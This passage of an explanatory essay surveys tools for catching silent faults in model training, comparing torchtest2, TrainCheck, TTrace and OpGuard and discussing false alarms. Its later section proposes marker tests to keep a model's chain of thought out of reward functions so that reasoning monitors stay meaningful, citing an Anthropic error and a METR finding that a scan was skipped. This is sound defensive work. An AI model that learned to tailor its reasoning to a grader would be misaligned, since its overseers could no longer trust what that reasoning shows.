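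One of swift's measurements is the effective sample size. If $w$ is the weight that the correction gives an answer, it is

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}\left[\left(w/\mathbb{E}[w]\right)^2\right]}$$

Four answers with equal weights give a value of 1. If one answer has a weight of 4 and the other three have 0, the value is 0.25, because the model is learning from only a quarter of its answers. The value is easy to interpret once someone has explained it, but a user who turns on the full set sees a screen of similar numbers, and the documentation gives no value at which to stop a run.

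### When showing more makes people notice less

Experiments with a simpler kind of model suggest that extra detail can do harm. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate apartment prices with help from a model. Some participants could see how the model calculated its prediction, while others saw only the prediction from the same model. Across a series of experiments with 3,800 people, those who could see the calculations of a model with few inputs were better at working out what it would predict. But people who could see a model's calculations were worse at spotting and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

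The participants were not engineers, and they were judging single predictions instead of debugging a program. Even so, the result shows that a display can help people understand a system while making them worse at noticing its errors. Kaur and colleagues' study of data scientists could not show this because it had no group without an interpretability tool.

More detail helped Luo and colleagues' AI auditor, but people can attend to less information, so a display that works for software may overload a person.

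People can also miss a problem on a display that shows very little. According to Jiang and colleagues, the loss stayed flat for seven days during the training of BloombergGPT, a language model for finance, before a developer noticed. The loss is the plot people watch most, and a plateau is one of the easier things to see in it.

### Four automatic checkers

If people overlook even the loss, software could do some of the checking. Gwardys's torchtest2 checks a model before training, and TrainCheck, by Jiang and colleagues, monitors a run as it happens. *TTrace*, later called nnTrace, compares training on many processors with training on one. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that engineers at ByteDance use to compare two training runs bit for bit.

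| Tool | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| torchtest2 | 2,561 faulty versions of 191 models it had not met before | Flagged 78% |
| TrainCheck | 20 real silent errors | Flagged 18 |
| TTrace | 11 known silent bugs in two libraries for distributed training | Flagged all 11 |
| OpGuard | 20 failures that ByteDance's engineers were already investigating | Located all 20 |

The results are not a ranking, because each team chose different faults. Plumbline, the system that Amazon uses, also belongs in this group.

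### Testing a model before training

torchtest2 runs 18 checks on a single batch, typically in about a second. They test rules that should hold for almost any model. For example, every parameter that the user wants to train should receive a gradient and change after one update.

Another check tests whether the model keeps examples separate. It replaces the first example in the batch with a copy of the second and confirms that the predictions for the other examples stay the same. GCViT, the image model with the published bug, failed this check. GCViT divides each image into windows and gives each window a summary of the whole image. For two images with two windows each, the windows belong to images 1, 1, 2, 2, but the code supplied the summaries for images 1, 2, 1, 2. One window of each image therefore received the other image's summary. Gwardys notes that nobody could see this from the loss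 or the accuracy.

Gwardys also tested the common advice to train on one small batch and see whether the model memorizes it. This check flagged only 22% of the faulty models, because many faults do not stop the loss from falling on a single batch. For instance, a model that mixes up its examples can still memorize them.

The 78% applies only to the kinds of fault that Gwardys inserted, which affected the model, its inputs, its loss or its optimizer. Many real faults occur elsewhere. Torchtest2 could not detect 15 of the 18 silent errors that TrainCheck's developers had published. Those 15 included data lost between processors, random seeds that made several data loaders fetch identical examples, and a training loop that never reset the gradients. Passing torchtest2 therefore gives a user good evidence about the model but almost none about the data pipeline or the training loop.

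### Rules learned from working programs

TrainCheck covers more of the program. It relies on training invariants, rules that should hold throughout a correct run, and infers them from other people's working code:

1. It runs example programs, such as official tutorials, and records their function calls and every change to the model and optimizer. For each array of numbers it stores a short code, called a hash, that changes if any number does.
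2. It proposes rules by filling in templates. One template states that two values should stay equal, another that one call should happen during another, and another that certain calls should come in a fixed order.
3. It sorts the recorded cases into those that obey each proposed rule and those that break it.
4. It looks for a condition that separates the two groups, and discards the rule if it finds none.
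5. During the user's own run, it tests the remaining rules wherever their conditions apply.

The weights of BLOOM show why the fourth step matters. A bug in DeepSpeed caused copies of some layers that should have stayed identical to diverge across processors. Weights usually differ between processors, because the software splits most large layers and gives each processor a different piece. In the recorded examples, the rule that a weight should be the same on every processor failed 38 times for every time it held, so a program that kept only the most common patterns would have discarded it. From a run on just two processors, TrainCheck found that the rule held whenever a weight was labeled as not split.

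BLOOM's developers took ten days to notice the bug. In a reproduction of it, the faulty clipping began in the second training step, and TrainCheck flagged it in the third. A difference of 0.00000001 in a single weight would have been enough to trigger the warning.

For comparison, Jiang and colleagues ran standard detectors on the same 20 errors, looking for spikes, bad trends and other anomalies in the loss, accuracy and gradient size. Together, the detectors caught two errors, both in models that had stopped learning. This is some of the best evidence that the usual plots are a poor way to find silent faults, whether the user works with high-level or low-level tools.

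TrainCheck caught 18 of 20 silent errors, but this is not an estimate of the share it would catch in ordinary use. Six of the 20 came from a set of 88 real errors that Jiang and colleagues had studied to design the tool, and they chose errors they could reproduce. TrainCheck is not designed to find poorly chosen settings, and it cannot check code that has gone through PyTorch's compiler. Because it stores hashes, it can detect that two arrays differ but not by how much.

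TrainCheck's performance also depends on the examples it learns from. When Jiang and colleagues supplied five tutorials at random, it caught 76% of the errors it could catch with well-chosen ones. It did worst on specialized features, which few tutorials use. It would probably miss bugs like the one in TRL's corrected KL penalty, which required three unusual settings at once.

### How different is too different?

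TTrace needs a version of the same model that runs on one processor, but no examples of healthy training. It gives both versions the same weights and data, runs a single step and compares the results of each layer. The numbers never match exactly, because splitting a calculation changes the order of the additions, which affects the rounding. The difficulty is deciding how large a difference rounding can explain.

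TTrace estimates this by running the single-processor version twice. The second time, it changes the input $X$ by a tiny random amount $\Delta X$, about the size of one rounding error. If $F$ is the single-processor version and $H$ the distributed one, it compares

$$\frac{\lVert H(X) - F(X) \rVert}{\lVert F(X) \rVert} \quad \text{with} \quad \frac{\lVert F(X + \Delta X) - F(X) \rVert}{\lVert F(X) \rVert}$$

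The right-hand side estimates how much a rounding error grows as it passes through the network. This gives each layer its own tolerance, which a single fixed threshold could not do. In the paper's plotted examples, differences in correct programs stayed close to this estimate, while bugs produced differences around a hundred times the size of a rounding error.

One of those bugs selected the wrong entries from the table that turns tokens into numbers. The error was large in the first few layers but gradually shrank in later layers, which were correct. The loss took 4,000 steps, or six hours and 40 minutes, to differ by 3% from a correct run's. TTrace found the bug in 54 seconds. To locate a fault, it then gives each layer the same new input in both versions, so that an error in one layer can't spread to the next.

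A tolerance can also cause a tool to miss small faults. Zhou and colleagues tried TTrace on their 20 failures from ByteDance, and it flagged 11. It missed those that corrupted only a few numbers, because the differences were no larger than the rounding it allowed for. Zhou and colleagues had developed a rival tool, and they had to adapt TTrace for the 16 failures that had no version that could run on one processor. Their explanation is still convincing, because any method with a tolerance must ignore differences below it.

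OpGuard compares two runs and flags any numerical difference, however small. It holds sources of harmless variation constant, such as random seeds and the choice between equivalent routines, so that two correct runs should match bit for bit. It then reports the first point where they differ. In one case, an alert about gradient size went off after more than 3,000 steps of a run on about a thousand processors, and experts spent five days on it without progress. With OpGuard, engineers found the cause in about 15 minutes. It was a timing fault that had been in a PyTorch routine for seven years and occasionally corrupted a few numbers. When the two compared runs first diverged, their losses differed by 0.00001.

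That time is the engineers' own rough estimate and covers only diagnosis. People at ByteDance normally use OpGuard after something looks wrong and simpler methods have failed, so it does little to reveal a fault that nobody suspects. One of its modes, however, runs continuously. It slows training by about 1% and has identified 21 machines with faulty hardware that had passed the manufacturers' checks.

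A tool can also avoid rounding altogether by checking the plan for a distributed run before the run begins. *TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) uses algebra to test whether the plan is mathematically equivalent to the model on one device. Zhou and colleagues point out that this check does not cover mistakes in the code that carries out the plan.

### False alarms

People learn to ignore a checker that often raises alarms about sound programs. The first version of torchtest2 that Gwardys tried on real models passed its own tests but reported failures in 21 of 103 healthy models. After repairs, a later version reported failures in 11 of 191 models it had not been run on before. Over repeated runs, it flagged 14 of these models. Gwardys judged that eight of the findings were true; for example, some models ignored the instruction to skip padding. Five were false alarms, and one came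 from how he had set up the test.

Even a low false-alarm rate can produce more alarms about sound models than about faulty ones, because most models are sound. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 models contain a fault of the kind torchtest2 can find. At the measured rates, torchtest2 would flag 39 of them, along with about 55 sound models. The library it replaces would flag 20 faulty models and about 224 sound ones. Users of that library would be right to doubt its alarms and might stop reading them.

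torchtest2 separates near-certain failures from warnings, and almost a quarter of the healthy models received one or the other. Gwardys suggests that users look for changes in the report, because a warning that appears after an edit is more informative than one that was always there. This is a sensible way to save attention, but it does not help with a fault that was present from the start.

Jiang and colleagues measured false-positive rates below 2% when TrainCheck learned its rules from five or six similar programs. Six programs can yield about 3,000 rules, so if 2% misfired, a healthy run would produce 60 false alarms. They kept only the 100 most important rules, which would reduce that to two at the same rate. In the Accelerate case, TrainCheck reported 100 broken rules, of which 52 pointed to the real fault. Many of these 52 were about the optimizer's update routine never running, and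 26 of the false alarms concerned an activation function that the model did not use. A specialist could sort these quickly, but a beginner might not know that the model didn't need that function.

Engineers who apply OpGuard to a new model usually find two to ten harmless differences, such as leftover values in unused padding. They take two or three minutes to dismiss each one, then write a one-line rule to stop it from appearing again. This keeps the alarms credible, but the rules accumulate, and a real fault that matched one would not trigger an alarm.

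### Tools that refuse to run

An error is harder to miss than a warning because it stops the run. The evaluation harness, which at most warns about a missing chat template, could instead require the user to choose whether to use one. TRL's GRPO trainer could likewise require the user to set a limit on answer length instead of applying its default of 256 tokens.

Requiring users to choose a setting makes sense when no single value suits most of them and a wrong value would distort the result without an obvious symptom. If a tool required a value for every setting, people would copy a block of values from an example and be no better informed. The error message for a missing value also has to explain the choice, since a user who has never heard of chat templates could otherwise pick one at random.

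Libraries can also refuse untested combinations of settings. The faulty KL correction in TRL arose from three options that each worked separately. If TRL had accepted only the combinations its developers had tested, a few specialists would have received an error message instead of a wrong penalty. This rule would sometimes have blocked combinations that worked, so a practical version would let users override it and would record each override.

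Some checks are quick enough for a library to run every time. torchtest2 compares the parameters that the optimizer holds with those in the model. If Accelerate had made the same comparison before the first step and stopped when they differed, the user whose model would not learn would have known why immediately. Roth's library similarly blocks a second use of the test data. Nobody appears to have measured how many mistakes such checks prevent, or how often users disable them.

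### A test for exposed reasoning

Training software could also refuse to start a run if the reward function would accidentally grade the chain of thought. To check this before training, the software could take a finished rollout from every environment and change the reasoning but not the answer or the model's actions. If the reward changes, it depends on the reasoning, and the software should not start training.

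This test works well for reward functions that always give the same score to the same input, but badly for a language model that grades inconsistently. Suppose a grader contradicts itself 3% of the time, and exposure to the reasoning changes another 1% of its scores. Developers would need about 5,300 comparisons with altered reasoning, and as many with unchanged reasoning, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The test would also pass a program that receives the reasoning but ignores it. That may be harmless today, but somebody could later edit the program to use the reasoning.

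A marker avoids both problems. The software inserts a random string into the reasoning and searches for it in everything that reaches the reward function, including prompts to any model the function calls. One rollout is enough to show that the reasoning is exposed, even if the grader is inconsistent. Developers would have to exempt monitors that are allowed to read the reasoning because their output never affects the reward.

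Testing each environment is also more likely to catch rare faults than reading a random sample of 100 inputs. A marker could have caught even Anthropic's smaller error if one of the test rollouts had included a request for the kind of report that the error affected. With a marker, no reader has to remember that the reasoning should be absent, but somebody must still have decided that the reward function should not receive it. Anthropic had apparently not done this for Claude Opus 4.

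### Will people stop watching the checks?

People may become complacent about automatic checks, as participants in the gauge experiments did about automation. Someone whose checker has passed every run for months may stop looking at the loss curve or reading the model's answers, which might reveal faults the checker doesn't cover.

The checker can also fail silently. For example, METR found that an Anthropic scan had not run on some environments. Readers can't tell from "no problems found" whether the software checked anything. A better report would include how many rules the software tested and how many it had to skip.

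Engineers are more likely to respond to clear alarms. ByteDance's engineers told Zhou and colleagues that ambiguous signals rarely justify deep investigation, and that knowing exactly where a fault occurred was usually enough for them to work out the cause themselves. A check that identifies the first wrong calculation therefore has an advantage over one that reports an unusual gradient, even if both detect the same fault.

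Teams could test whether people still respond to alarms by occasionally planting a known fault in a short run. The checker needs repair if no alarm sounds, but if one sounds and nobody responds, the checker works and people have stopped using it. Planted faults might also keep people alert, since participants in the gauge experiments caught far more failures when the reliability of their routine varied. No one seems to have tried this with people who train models.
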